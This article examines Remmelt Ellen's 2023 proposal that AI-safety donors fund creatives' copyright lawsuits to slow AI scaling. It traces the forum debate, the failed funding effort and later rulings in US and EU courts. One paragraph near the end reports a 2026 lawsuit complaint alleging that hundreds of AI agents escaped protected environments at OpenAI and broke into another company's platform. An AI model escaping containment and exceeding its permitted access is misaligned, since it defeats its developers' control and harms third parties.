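# Remmelt Ellen's 2023 call for AI pause advocates to ally with artists, workers and AI-ethics groups

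## What Ellen proposed and how the forum received it

On 22 September 2023 Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the research programme AI Safety Camp, published a short post titled "We are not alone" on the Effective Altruism Forum. The forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out, using evidence and argument, how to do the most good. Many people in the movement fear that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Ellen asked the forum's readers to support people outside the movement who were already fighting AI companies for their own reasons, starting by funding copyright lawsuits by "creatives", Ellen's word for artists, writers, photographers, voice actors and others whose work companies use to train AI models. The aim was to keep the companies from "scaling" unsafe AI, or making it more capable and more widely used by adding data, computing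 power and money.

Six months earlier, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which has since gathered 31,810 signatures, had brought the idea of a halt into the newspapers. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop quickly. They worried about propaganda and lost jobs as well as machines that might one day replace humanity. The works they cited in support included "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell on the harms of large language models.

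The four objected within days. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, they wrote that the harms of "so-called AI" are already here and follow from what people and corporations do with automated systems. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks that distinguish synthetic media from real, but found them "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype", as quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. Axbom (2023) quotes a passage in which they tied the Future of Life Institute to longtermism, a school of thought that gives great weight to the far future, and to dreams of space colonies and trillions of digital people. Mitchell was blunter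 in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, where she said ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". The letter's signatories had also asked for outside audits and for liability when AI does harm, so the two sides wanted several of the same laws but disagreed about which danger justified them.

That fight was part of a longer dispute between two groups. The "AI safety" community is concerned mainly with catastrophe or human extinction from advanced AI, while "AI ethics" researchers and advocates are concerned mainly with present harms such as bias, exploitation and concentrated power. Luke Thorburn and co-authors collected both groups' grievances in *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023). People in AI ethics complained that the safety community belittled their expertise, drew money and attention away from them, and helped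 companies by advertising how powerful AI would be. People in AI safety complained that their critics dismissed the risk of uncontrollable AI without argument and insulted them, even accusing them of racism and eugenics. Thorburn and colleagues traced much of this conflict to a factual disagreement about how likely AI is to escape human control. They also found that both groups doubted whether technology companies took responsibility seriously, and Ellen hoped to unite them around that shared doubt.

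Events over the summer did not ease the split between the AI-safety and AI-ethics sides. In May, Goudarzi (2023) reported that more than 350 people, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Critics writing in Scientific American answered that the real threat was wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography. When the European Commission took up the statement's wording, Ellen saw the same split, with the safety side excited and the ethics side critical.

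Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism then organised a debate on the forum about whether to push for a pause. His announcement, *Debate series*, listed participants including the pause advocate Holly Elmore, Nora Belrose of the AI research group EleutherAI, and an anonymous researcher from a major AI laboratory. Scott Alexander wrote afterwards in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* that everyone involved thought AI was dangerous, but they still could not agree on what a pause was, whether it was possible or whether it would help. Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, thought a working global pause was unlikely and would need enforcement powers so great that they risked permanent tyranny. Some readers found the discussion too narrow. In the comment thread *Will someone write about the symbolic importance of the ask*, one suggested inviting people who campaign among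 the public, and another called the posts "legally naive" because nobody had dealt with the First Amendment. Ellen's post, which was about campaigners and courts, appeared as the debate was ending.

In a profile on the funding site Manifund, Ellen describes starting in effective altruism (EA) movement-building in 2015, co-founding Effective Altruism Netherlands and helping to launch the first AI Safety Camp. Ellen now coordinates the camp's projects on stopping or pausing AI, but has left the EA community. Writing on the forum as Remmelt, Ellen explains that the community pursues technocratic projects that could have ruinous side effects, prefers influencing outcomes to letting people choose together, and proselytises without listening. Ellen also believes that nobody can find a way to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as broadly capable as a person. Someone who believes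 this has good reason to seek lasting restrictions rather than a pause that only buys time for safety research.

### The argument in five steps

Ellen responded to some in the safety community who had said that outsiders would not act effectively to restrict AI, because they do not share the aim of preventing extinction.

1. Other communities are already restricting AI. Ellen was in touch with creatives, data workers (the often low-paid people who label training data or moderate content), journalists, veterans, product-safety experts, AI-ethics researchers and climate researchers, all of them organising against harms they could see.
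2. They can enforce existing law now, whereas new law might take one or two years to pass and might not pass at all. Companies scrape the web to train general-purpose models, and Ellen held that in doing so they break laws on copyright, personal data and child sexual abuse material. Ellen's term for turning such material into a commercial product without consent is "data laundering". Creatives had by then filed six class actions in the United States and none in the European Union, where Ellen thought the case stronger.
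3. AI-ethics researchers support the creatives but lack funds. The AI-safety community has funds and has stood by.
4. If safety funders paid for creatives' lawsuits, they would restrict the data available for scaling and also calm the quarrel, since a court asks whether a defendant caused a specific damage and leaves the ideology aside.
5. The first case could become a template. Employment and whistleblowing law could protect workers, tort and product-safety law could limit harmful uses, and environmental rules could limit polluting computing hardware.

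Ellen later expanded the last step into a general scheme. *What are ways to prevent development of dangerous AI?* lists data, work, uses and hardware as the four things anyone needs to scale AI, and says different communities can restrict each of them in parallel. Its long-term goals go far beyond the 2023 post, and include bans on machines that learn more than one job and on hardware that can process more than the data people have selected for a limited use.

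Some of the steps are weaker than others. Nobody in the comments disputed that other communities were already acting. The claim about money is more contested, and Thorburn and colleagues noted that some in AI safety deny that the imbalance exists. A sympathetic commenter doubted that a one-sided gesture from the safety community would do much to calm the quarrel. Ellen replied that the two communities "are never going to like each other", but that money given without conditions might ease the hostility and keep them from obstructing each other's work. Ellen added that the safety side would lose nothing by the gesture if the lawsuits served its own ends anyway. The fourth step therefore depends on whether lawsuits slow AI, which several commenters doubted.

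The template drew a sharper objection from one commenter, who thought the proposed laws were poorly targeted because OpenAI and Meta pay their researchers well and because an AI that runs on nuclear power is no less dangerous than one that runs on coal. Ellen replied that the companies underpay a much larger number of outsourced data workers. Ellen conceded the point about energy but added that making and running the hardware also causes chemical pollution and local damage. This supports the environmental case as a grievance that many people share. It does less to show that cleaner computing would be slower, which is the claim that matters to a reader who cares only about extinction.

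Ellen's funding proposal was much smaller than the five steps. It was a litigation plan, drafted that same day for a funder. Ellen replaced the project description with a bracketed placeholder, so forum readers could judge the reasoning but had no defendant, budget or requested remedy to examine.

One commenter complained, "You don't actually mention Pause!", and added that a pause would solve every problem on Ellen's list. The post had mentioned a pause only in the name of the debate week. Ellen replied in full support of an indefinite pause but asked how it would come about, having so far seen only "a bunch of signatures" and some good tweets, and nothing connecting them to a company's decision to stop training. The commenter proposed mass protests and letters to representatives, to make governments force the companies to stop. Ellen liked that as a first step and asked what law those politicians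 would then use. Another commenter wanted national limits on computing power and data, followed by international treaties. Ellen pointed out that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty took from 1946 to 1968, even with photographs of the bomb to help persuade people. Ellen and the commenters agreed on the goal but differed over which institution could act soonest.

### Why Ellen distrusted risk-based regulation

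Most people working on AI policy in the safety community wanted rules requiring someone to evaluate a model's risks and the developer to reduce them. Ellen thought such rules would fail, and quoted a law article to explain why. Under risk regulation, regulators usually assume that society will adopt a technology, then look for ways to reduce the harm. They can overlook serious harm to individuals when the collective benefit looks large. Taking part is expensive for the people affected, and if they lose the right to sue, regulators lose the steady supply of information that lawsuits bring. The article contrasts this with precaution, as practised by the US Food and Drug Administration for medicines and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for reactors, which keep a product off the market until its maker has shown it to be safe enough.

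Ellen's second reason was lobbying. Companies have the technical knowledge, so they end up helping to define and then measure the risks, whereas in court the most they can do is try not to lose. Ellen gave three examples: OpenAI's lobbying against a "high risk" label for its GPT models, what Ellen called the subtle capture of Britain's AI-safety initiatives, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in which the company set its own conditions for building more powerful models. Ellen read the policy as letting Anthropic keep scaling as long as its staff or board rate the chance of large-scale devastation as low enough.

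A commenter objected that there were "basically zero restrictions on model scaling" at the time, so it was hard to see how regulation could make things worse. Ellen replied that company leaders expected regulation and were preparing for it, so a weak law should be compared with the stronger law that might otherwise have passed, rather than with having no restrictions. Ellen would count it as a loss if the companies steered politicians towards respectable-looking rules that left scaling alone.

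The reply is logically sound, but it depends on a stronger law having been achievable, and Ellen offered no evidence that one was. In the same comments, Ellen doubted that there was the political will to ban systems larger than GPT-4. The law article's examples also weaken the conclusion. Drug approval and reactor licensing are both forms of regulation, passed by legislatures and run by agencies, and they restrict far more than most lawsuits do. Taken at face value, the passage supports a stricter statute, close to the ban on the largest models that Alexander described as what a successful pause would look like. Ellen's preference for the courts therefore rests mainly on speed and on the lobbying argument.

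The premise of zero restrictions no longer holds, though the new restrictions match neither side's expectations. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration had spent two months restricting and selectively releasing the most advanced models, with few rules and little transparency. Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of another and split it into restricted tiers. These executive decisions governed who could use finished models and did not set the limit on training that Ellen and the commenter had been arguing about.

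### The reception in numbers

The figures below are as of August 2026 and come from the EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)* page, which collects posts from the debate and related posts.

| Post | Author | Points | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Case for AI Safety Advocacy to the Public | Holly Elmore | 263 | 58 |
| AI Pause Will Likely Backfire | Nora Belrose | 141 | 167 |
| How could a moratorium fail? | David Manheim | 49 | 4 |
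| We are not alone | Remmelt Ellen | 28 | 30 |
| Unions for AI safety? | dEAsign | 7 | 12 |

A post's points are its upvotes minus its downvotes, with established users' votes counting for more. Points measure how warmly the forum members who voted felt about a post, and Ellen's scored poorly beside the best-known contributions. They don't measure how many people read it, whether a funder acted on it or whether its argument is right. The comparison is also uneven, because West had invited Elmore and Belrose, whose pieces take 13 or 14 minutes to read, while Ellen's takes four and omits the project it was meant to win support for. Scores also continue to change slowly. In a copy of the same EA Forum page from May 2025, Elmore's post had 258 points.

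Other posts about outside pressure scored higher than Ellen's 28 points, so his score does not show that the forum rejected such pressure in general. Elmore's post, which scored far above the others in the table, also called on the safety community to turn outwards, in that case to the general public. Ellen's "Fifteen Lawsuits against OpenAI" reached 55 points after March 2024. The two posts that proposed alliances with particular groups, Ellen's with creatives and dEAsign's with unions, scored lowest in the table, but two posts are too few to establish a pattern.

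The comments give a better idea of what readers thought, though many of the 30 are Ellen's own replies. One reader liked the plan's general spirit and asked about the details. Another defended it by comparing it to environmentalists joining local residents to oppose a coal plant. A third opposed it outright, fearing that nuisance lawsuits would turn sympathetic people inside the AI companies against the safety community.

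## Using lawsuits to slow AI development

The commenter who opposed Ellen's plan expected the lawsuits to "end up only being a minor nuisance". For the lawsuits to slow AI development, four things would have to happen in turn.

1. A harmed group sues under an existing law. It needs money for years of litigation, and proof that the company copied its work, which is hard to get when companies keep their training data secret.
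2. A court awards damages or grants an injunction, an order to stop doing something. This affects training only if the training itself is unlawful. A company that broke the law only in how it obtained the data can obtain it another way.
3. The data becomes costly or unavailable. The cost has to be high even for a company that raises billions of dollars, and the company must have no good substitute.
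4. Training slows. The lost data has to matter to the next model's abilities, and rivals, including those abroad, have to face the same limits.

In 2023, one commenter raised the problem of substitutes by linking to a Microsoft paper about a small model trained largely on synthetic text, meaning text written by another AI. Ellen granted that licensed textbooks might be enough for a fairly good chatbot, but doubted that a model could handle news or social situations without learning from text about them. Developers now use synthetic text, though much of it still depends on the web. For example, the European consortium OpenEuroLLM gets an extra 100 billion words for each of the smaller languages by machine-translating web pages (Drabczyk and Tarkowski, 2026, *Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union*).

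### Coal plants and training runs

Ellen's model was the Sierra Club, an American environmental group. While Congress argued about the climate, Ellen wrote, the group sued "coal plant after coal plant" over whatever violations it could find, and kept coal from expanding under the first Trump administration. A commenter explained that such lawsuits can work even when the people suing don't care about carbon. Residents may object only to missing planning permission and a spoiled view, but their lawsuits cost the developer money and delay the project. Because new sites are hard to find, the developer may abandon it.

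A coal plant needs a specific site and several permits, and opponents can challenge each permit before the plant is built. A training run needs chips, electricity, engineers and data, but no American law requires a permit to start one. The data is also easy to copy. A company can collect it before anyone sues and use it in another country, and the finished model keeps working even if a judge later orders the company to delete the data. Data centres are the closest equivalent to coal plants in AI because they need land, power and planning consent. The analogy therefore supports local challenges to construction better than it supports copyright claims.

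The two industries also respond differently to defeat. Utilities that gave up on a coal plant could switch to cheap gas or renewables, which was roughly what the Sierra Club's lawyers wanted. An AI company that can no longer train on one set of books looks for another and builds the same product.

### What American courts have decided

The thriller novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup found that training chatbots on copyrighted books was legal but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). He found that the training was fair use, the US doctrine that allows some copying without permission, and also accepted Anthropic's practice of buying and scanning printed books. A company could therefore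 still train on the same books if it bought a copy of each, so the authors' victory did not limit the training that Ellen wanted to restrict.

Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion. Another judge gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. She rejected objections that the payout was too small, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026). Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files but did not have to withdraw or retrain any model.

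Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors covers about 482,000 books, or roughly $3,110 a book. The judge set aside about $101.5 million for the authors' lawyers, according to Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*, which leaves about $2,900 a book. The parties announced the deal in September 2025, the same week Anthropic said it had raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion. The settlement equalled 11.5% of that funding round and 0.8% of the valuation.

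A trial could have cost Anthropic far more. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that a defendant wilfully infringes. For 482,000 books, the maximum is about $72 billion, or 40% of what investors thought the company was worth. An award near that size might well have slowed Anthropic down, but it would have been a penalty for piracy, which other developers could have avoided by paying for their books.

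Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* in Meta's favour. Thirteen authors had sued over the training of Meta's Llama models. Chhabria thought that training without permission would often be illegal, because a flood of machine-written books could ruin the market for the originals, but he found that these authors had offered no real evidence of such harm. Alsup had rejected this market-harm theory, but it still gives Ellen's plan its best chance in the United States, because a plaintiff who proved the harm would show that the training was unlawful regardless of how the company got the books. Ellen never described that outcome as likely, and cited a prediction market that gave a 24% chance of US copyright law making image generators trained on scraped art illegal in 2027.

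### Whether EU law forbids commercial data mining

Ellen thought artists had a stronger case in Europe, and wrote that commercial text and data mining (TDM), the automated copying and analysis of large bodies of works, "is illegal" in the EU. This is wrong as a general statement. The EU's 2019 copyright directive contains two exceptions for TDM. Article 3 lets research organisations and heritage institutions mine works for scientific research. Article 4 lets anyone, including companies, mine lawfully accessible works unless the rightsholder has opted out.

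Ellen relied on a limit that the 2019 directive carries over from a 2001 directive, under which copyright exceptions may not prejudice "the legitimate interests of the rightholder" or conflict with the normal exploitation of the work. Ellen quoted this wording from the 2001 directive's preamble. That directive's binding article is weaker and forbids only *unreasonable* prejudice. Ellen still had a real argument, because an AI system that competes with the illustrators whose pictures it was trained on arguably does prejudice their interests unreasonably.

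An adviser to the Court of Justice of the European Union has now considered that argument, in the first case on generative AI to reach the court. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, had sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, delivered on 3 November, Szpunar (2026) examined each part of the limit and found no conflict with normal exploitation and no unreasonable prejudice to rightsholders. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he considered the training questions hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained on Like Company's articles. He answered them for completeness and concluded that the exception generally permits training. He called some of these views provisional, and the opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule.

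KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) explains that developers still may not take works from obvious pirate sites or get around technical protections, and that they must respect machine-readable opt-outs such as robots.txt, a file that lists the pages automated crawlers should not visit. If enough rightsholders opted out, Article 4 could restrict data in roughly the way Ellen wanted, without anyone having to prove that mining is illegal in general.

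The setback reported in Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach copyright rules* (2026) is the part of the opinion about Gemini's answers. Google may infringe publishers' rights when the chatbot fetches a news article and repeats its wording so closely that nobody needs the original, or when it bypasses a paywall to fetch the article. Google can fix both problems, or pay publishers, without training any less. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, doubts that publishers can demand much and points out that no competition authority has found that they can bargain with Google.

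Germany's leading case concerns LAION, a non-profit that compiled a public dataset of 5.85 billion pairs of images and captions. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION for copying a picture. A Hamburg court ruled for LAION in September 2024 under the research exception to copyright, according to the *AI & Copyright Case Tracker*, a list of European cases kept by the law firm Taylor Wessing. Ellen had argued in the forum comments that LAION could not claim to be doing research, because it took money and computing power from the company Stability AI. But the Hamburg appeal court held in December 2025 that LAION could rely on the research exception and a second exception, and that both also apply to AI training. Kneschke appealed again. dpa-AFX's *Streit um KI-Datensatz* (2026) reported that the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, had scheduled a hearing for 3 September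 2026, and Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December as the date of its decision.

In November 2025 a regional court in Munich ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a society that collects royalties for musicians. It found that ChatGPT's underlying model contained song lyrics that users could extract, which made the model itself an unlawful copy. If that reasoning is upheld in OpenAI's appeal, a judge could in principle forbid the use of a model, which would be far more serious than damages. A week earlier the High Court in London had reached nearly the opposite result in a suit by the picture library Getty Images against Stability AI, holding that a model that does not store the pictures is not an infringing copy of them. That decision is also under appeal. Getty had already dropped its claim about the training because it lacked evidence that any of it took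 place in Britain.

As far as public reports show, no court had stopped the training of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) by early December 2026. Copyright law has slowed other developers. Drabczyk and Tarkowski held eight interviews with people from seven European projects, most of them non-commercial, about how they obtain data. A Slovenian team spent two years negotiating for its national library's digitised collection. PLLUM, a Polish consortium of research institutions, gave up the more permissive copyright exception for research because businesses would also use its model. The French company Pleias trains only on openly licensed text and accepts that its models are less capable. Eight interviews are too few to measure the effect across Europe, but they suggest that the law most burdens small, cautious developers, who are not the ones Ellen was worried about.

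### Lawsuits over dangerous products

Ellen hoped that copyright cases would become a template for suits over harmful uses. Such suits have since been filed, but they don't follow that template. Tech Policy Press reported that eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The states want to change how OpenAI sells and safeguards ChatGPT. A win could make releases slower and more expensive, but it would not restrict what OpenAI trains.

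A lawsuit filed on 12 November 2026 comes closest to Ellen's idea, although nothing connects it to Ellen's post. Four non-profits, including the consumer group Public Citizen and the child-safety group Heat Initiative, asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). They are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a judge forbid unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful include recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones, and the building of superintelligence. The day after the filing, no defendant had responded and no judge had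 ruled.

This suit avoids the weak middle links of Ellen's chain because it targets development directly and doesn't depend on data becoming scarce. But its first two links are harder to establish. No statute forbids superintelligence by name, so the plaintiffs must persuade a judge that broad language about business practices covers it. They must also show that they have lost money or property, although California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an advocacy group can meet this test by diverting its resources to fight a practice.

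Opponents of a slowdown can also use existing law. The Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) describes a suit that accuses the four companies of breaking antitrust law and harming paying subscribers by coordinating to slow AI development. If the suit succeeds, companies that want to pause together will have a new reason not to do so.

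### The commenters' objections and the later record

A commenter warned that losing in court sets unfavorable precedents, citing the US Federal Trade Commission's failed cases against technology companies. Ellen agreed, writing that artists suing over the image generator Stable Diffusion had made technical mistakes and that a European case should be prepared more carefully. Ellen also thought the risk was smaller in Europe, where civil-law courts do not set formal precedents.

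The commenter's warning has held up well. Under the first LAION ruling, a photographer could opt out in ordinary language in a website's terms. Kneschke appealed, and the higher court decided that an opt-out must be machine-readable and that the rightsholder must prove it was valid. In May 2026 a Danish appeal court cited that decision when it ruled against a housing website that had worded its opt-out for human readers. Ellen's point about civil law also doesn't apply to the Court of Justice, whose interpretations bind national courts throughout the EU. If its judges follow Szpunar on training, a publisher with no proof that Google trained on its articles will have weakened the legal position of artists in every member state.

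Another objection was that lawsuits come after the harm, while an AI system might become dangerous suddenly, perhaps before its developer released it. Ellen accepted this reasoning for people who find that scenario plausible, but did not find it plausible. Something like a mild version has since happened. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the filing in the November suit, alleges that in July hundreds of AI agents escaped from protected environments at OpenAI and broke into another company's platform, and that OpenAI noticed only days later. No lawsuit could have prevented that, but the incident gave the plaintiffs evidence for seeking a court order to prevent something worse. The objection is therefore strongest if the first serious accident would leave no chance to sue afterward.

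A commenter who wanted a global moratorium asked whether any lawsuit would finish within six to twelve months, and offered to contribute money if one would. Ellen answered that each lawsuit involves few parties and an established procedure, and that many can run at once, whereas a moratorium needs agreement among governments that companies are lobbying. *Bartz* was quick for such a case, but it took longer than the commenter's twelve-month limit. The ruling on fair use came ten months after filing, and final approval of the settlement came after 23 months. The official Bartz v Anthropic Settlement Site expected the first payments in the week of 23 November 2026, 27 months after filing. Governments have not agreed on a global moratorium in the three years since Ellen's answer, so he was right that the alternative was not faster.

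The same commenter pointed out that royalties might satisfy artists and do nothing about extinction. Ellen replied that creatives want companies to ask for their consent as well as pay them, and that most of those Ellen had spoken to wanted no large models regurgitating their work. Some surely do, but others accept payment. Authors and publishers have claimed about 91% of the books in the Anthropic settlement, and GEMA exists to license music. Even plaintiffs who would prefer a ban can usually get only what the court or the defendant offers. So far that has been money or a technical fix. Stability AI, for example, agreed to block certain prompts, and Getty dropped part of its claim. The non-profits in the November suit are harder to satisfy with money because they have asked for an injunction, not damages.

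## Ellen's attempts to fund and organise an alliance

Ellen wanted AI-safety donors to fund lawsuits by artists, writers or data workers, without asking the recipients to share a fear of extinction. The recipients could then bring cases they could not otherwise afford, and might come to trust people they had seen as allies of the AI companies. Ellen hoped that this trust would make later campaigns possible, and had started looking for donors before writing the forum post.

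### The 2023 Manifund proposal

In the summer of 2023, posting as Remmelt, Ellen asked for money on the funding site Manifund to start an organisation that would help harmed groups sue AI companies. Ellen argued to AI safety donors that researchers had made little progress in a decade or more of work on controlling advanced AI, while companies had made a great deal of progress in scaling it. Slowing the companies, Ellen said, would give researchers time to find a method of control or to discover that none exists. Ellen already believed that none exists, but told donors that the difference did not matter for the grant.

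Ellen had talked with leaders of the Concept Art Association, the European Guild for AI Regulation, the National Association of Voice Actors, the Authors Guild and DAIR, among others, but did not say that these groups had agreed to anything. The month before, Ellen had co-organised a Legal Actions Day in Brussels, hosted by the International Center for Future Generations, which produced two leads. The head of litigation at a longtermist organisation decided to "probably" hire two legal experts to compare ways of restricting data scraping in the EU, if a wealthy donor would pay for them. Ellen was also working with the Good Lobby to find lawyers who would give free initial advice on a European copyright case.

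The budget had five lines.

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Six months' pay for Ellen to coordinate the project | $40,000 |
| Pay for Tony Trupia, who was suing OpenAI without a lawyer, to keep campaigning | $40,000 |
| Research for a class action by data workers against OpenAI, which a law group was preparing | $45,000 |
| Research for a European copyright case | $45,000 |
| Two legal experts for four weeks, at about $150 an hour, to compare European legal routes | $48,000 |

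Ellen asked for the first $40,000, or for one of the other budget lines instead, and would add more as money came in. The five lines total $218,000. If funding exceeded $85,000, Ellen planned to open a separate account for legal funds and recruit a panel of lawyers to advise on cases.

Ellen explained that funding from AI Safety Camp had just run out and that the coordinating had been done in spare time, so the first money would probably have paid a coordinator rather than a plaintiff. Trupia's case also didn't fit well with a plan to help creatives. Ellen later described Trupia as a friend and listed the suit under "mission betrayal", next to Elon Musk's, rather than under copyright.

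Ellen's Manifund profile lists no donation to the lawsuits project. One supporter, Kerry Vaughan, offered $500 outside the platform, but no public record shows whether Ellen took it. The same profile lists about $154,000 in donations to three editions of AI Safety Camp, another of Ellen's projects. The camp had alumni from previous years who could vouch for it, while the lawsuits project was new and Ellen had left out details for fear of alerting the companies.

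The plan was also circular. Ellen expected wealthy donors to arrive after three months or more, once the legal experts had finished their research, but that research needed funding from a wealthy donor. In *Fifteen Lawsuits against OpenAI*, posted in March 2024, Ellen reported that the organisation Legal Priorities, presumably the one from the Brussels meeting, had nearly got the money the year before. The European Guild for AI Regulation was "making headway" but "seriously underfunded". Trupia's suit had stalled, and a British firm wanted to sue over the treatment of workers during ChatGPT's development.

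A reader of the copy of *Fifteen Lawsuits against OpenAI* on LessWrong, a forum with many of the same users, asked what anyone could do for the badly paid data workers in Kenya. Ellen answered that the workers had started a union and that other workers' groups were preparing legal action on very small budgets, and added, "I'm just waiting for a funder to reach out". It is unclear whether any of these projects later found a funder. A photographer, a publisher and a royalty society brought the European cases that have gone furthest, and none of the three has a known link to Ellen's plan.

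### Whether money could ease the quarrel

Ellen thought a donation would work better with AI-ethics researchers than another invitation to debate. Ellen wrote that these researchers are quick to notice imbalances of power and were frustrated that so much money moved around the safety community while its members seemed not to care about harms already happening. A donation would address that complaint directly, and it would also look good to the public, whose opinion of longtermist projects was getting worse.

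The commenter who doubted that a one-sided gesture would help had become more pessimistic about the quarrel over the previous year. Neither person in the exchange could point to a case where someone had tried such a gesture. Ellen later described a failed attempt in an April 2025 forum post, writing that a fund had suddenly cancelled a promised grant for political reasons it did not explain, and that the recipient then decided to have nothing more to do with the safety community. Ellen identified neither party, so outsiders cannot check the story. It shows how money could make the quarrel worse, because a group that depends on a donor has to worry about losing the donor's favour.

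Ellen pitched the lawsuits to safety donors as a way to slow AI, which made unconditional gifts harder. A donor who gives for that reason will prefer a case that might stop training to one that might win artists good royalties, and will be disappointed if the artists settle. Grants for a group's general running costs would avoid much of this problem. By 2025 Ellen was recommending such grants, urging forum readers to fund more full-time staff at groups such as the Algorithmic Justice League, the Tech Workers Coalition and Turkopticon, whatever the groups' ideologies.

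Some of the resistance was to Ellen personally. On the Manifund page, the commenter J C objected that Ellen was asking the community for money while "publicly insulting us all" on Twitter. J C quoted several of Ellen's posts, including one that read "Sums up the longtermist AI con game". Ellen replied that the quotations "express my views well" and that they criticised the community's conduct, such as its support for DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Ellen had raised the same concerns privately for years and had also argued in public with Timnit Gebru, so the community was not the only target of Ellen's criticism. Vaughan thought that holding such criticism against an applicant would set a bad precedent, and offered the $500 to reward Ellen's courage.

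J C answered that a habit of insults was at least relevant when someone was asking for money to handle delicate politics better than others had. That is a fair point about this job, because although Ellen's largest budget request was for legal experts, the first was for "bridge-building", which had to include the safety donors too. In the same exchange, Ellen admitted to having reached a limit after more than a hundred conversations with effective altruists and their allies, and saw little point in trying to connect them with other communities while they kept to their own circles.

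### Pressure from inside or outside the companies

People in AI safety distinguish an "inside game" of influencing companies through friendly relations from an "outside game" of public, legal or political pressure. The forum commenter who opposed Ellen's plan wanted both, and accepted protests and asking governments for a moratorium. But the commenter objected to nuisance lawsuits, arguing that sympathetic employees would conclude that the safety community was acting in bad faith, and that the community would then lose the people who could turn outside pressure into useful changes.

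Ellen replied that friendly relations had mostly helped the companies grow. The safety community had given them money, recruits and intellectual support when they were small, and had lost its leverage once they no longer needed that help. If members now held back for fear that company leaders would drop them, the leaders had the power in the relationship. Ellen preferred the approach of animal-welfare groups, which publicise a company's failings and draft binding commitments for it to sign, then increase public pressure while they negotiate. Ellen also doubted that funders who would not help creatives enforce existing laws could be relied on to enforce future ones.

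The commenter agreed that the old approach had relied too much on the inside game, but thought it had made sense when the movement was small and the public seemed impossible to convince. The remaining disagreement was whether lawsuits in particular would lose the movement more goodwill than they were worth. The animal-welfare example does not settle this. Those campaigners also talk to executives, which is the combination the commenter wanted, but they attack the company in public at the same time. This suggests that executives will negotiate with people they dislike.

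J C had made a related objection on Manifund, asking how taking people to court could cause less conflict than talking to them. Ellen answered that some conflict with the companies was inevitable, and that the conflict to avoid was between the safety community and the people AI was already harming. J C also questioned whether the community had ever had leverage to lose, since it had gained its access to company leaders by being cooperative. Ellen's claim about leverage is easier to support for the early years, when the companies needed outside money and staff, than for 2023, when the largest could get both elsewhere.

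Authors, newspapers and coders sued OpenAI without safety money, so the companies faced copyright lawsuits with or without it. The commenter feared how insiders would react if they learned that safety donors had paid for a case. No donor is known to have paid for one under Ellen's plan, and the prediction remains untested.

### Stop and pause projects at AI Safety Camp

Ellen had more success organising people than funding lawsuits. AI Safety Camp is a part-time online programme in which volunteers work in teams for about three months. Ellen ran its area for projects to restrict AI development, while co-organiser Linda Linsefors, and later Robert Kralisch, handled the technical projects. Ellen and Linsefors wrote in *Funding case AI Safety Camp* that they hoped to increase the number of restriction projects from four to 15 in the next edition. Ellen repeated that "we are not alone" in an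 August 2024 call for proposals, *Some reasons to start a project to stop harmful AI*, and asked for projects that took other communities' concerns into account.

The area did not grow as planned. In *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, a fundraising page from the end of 2024, Ellen reported about five stop or pause projects in each of 2024 and 2025, and about five times as many on other subjects. The donor Austin Chen gave that edition $1,000 but was "specifically hesitant to fund the stop/pause agenda". Chen disliked the polarisation it caused and, if forced to choose, might have preferred AGI to come sooner. Ellen asked whether the polarisation came from the idea itself or from how people pursued it, and argued that even someone who expects researchers to solve the safety problem should want to give them more time. Linsefors, who unlike Ellen thinks technical safety work is worth pursuing,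 also defended the stop and pause projects.

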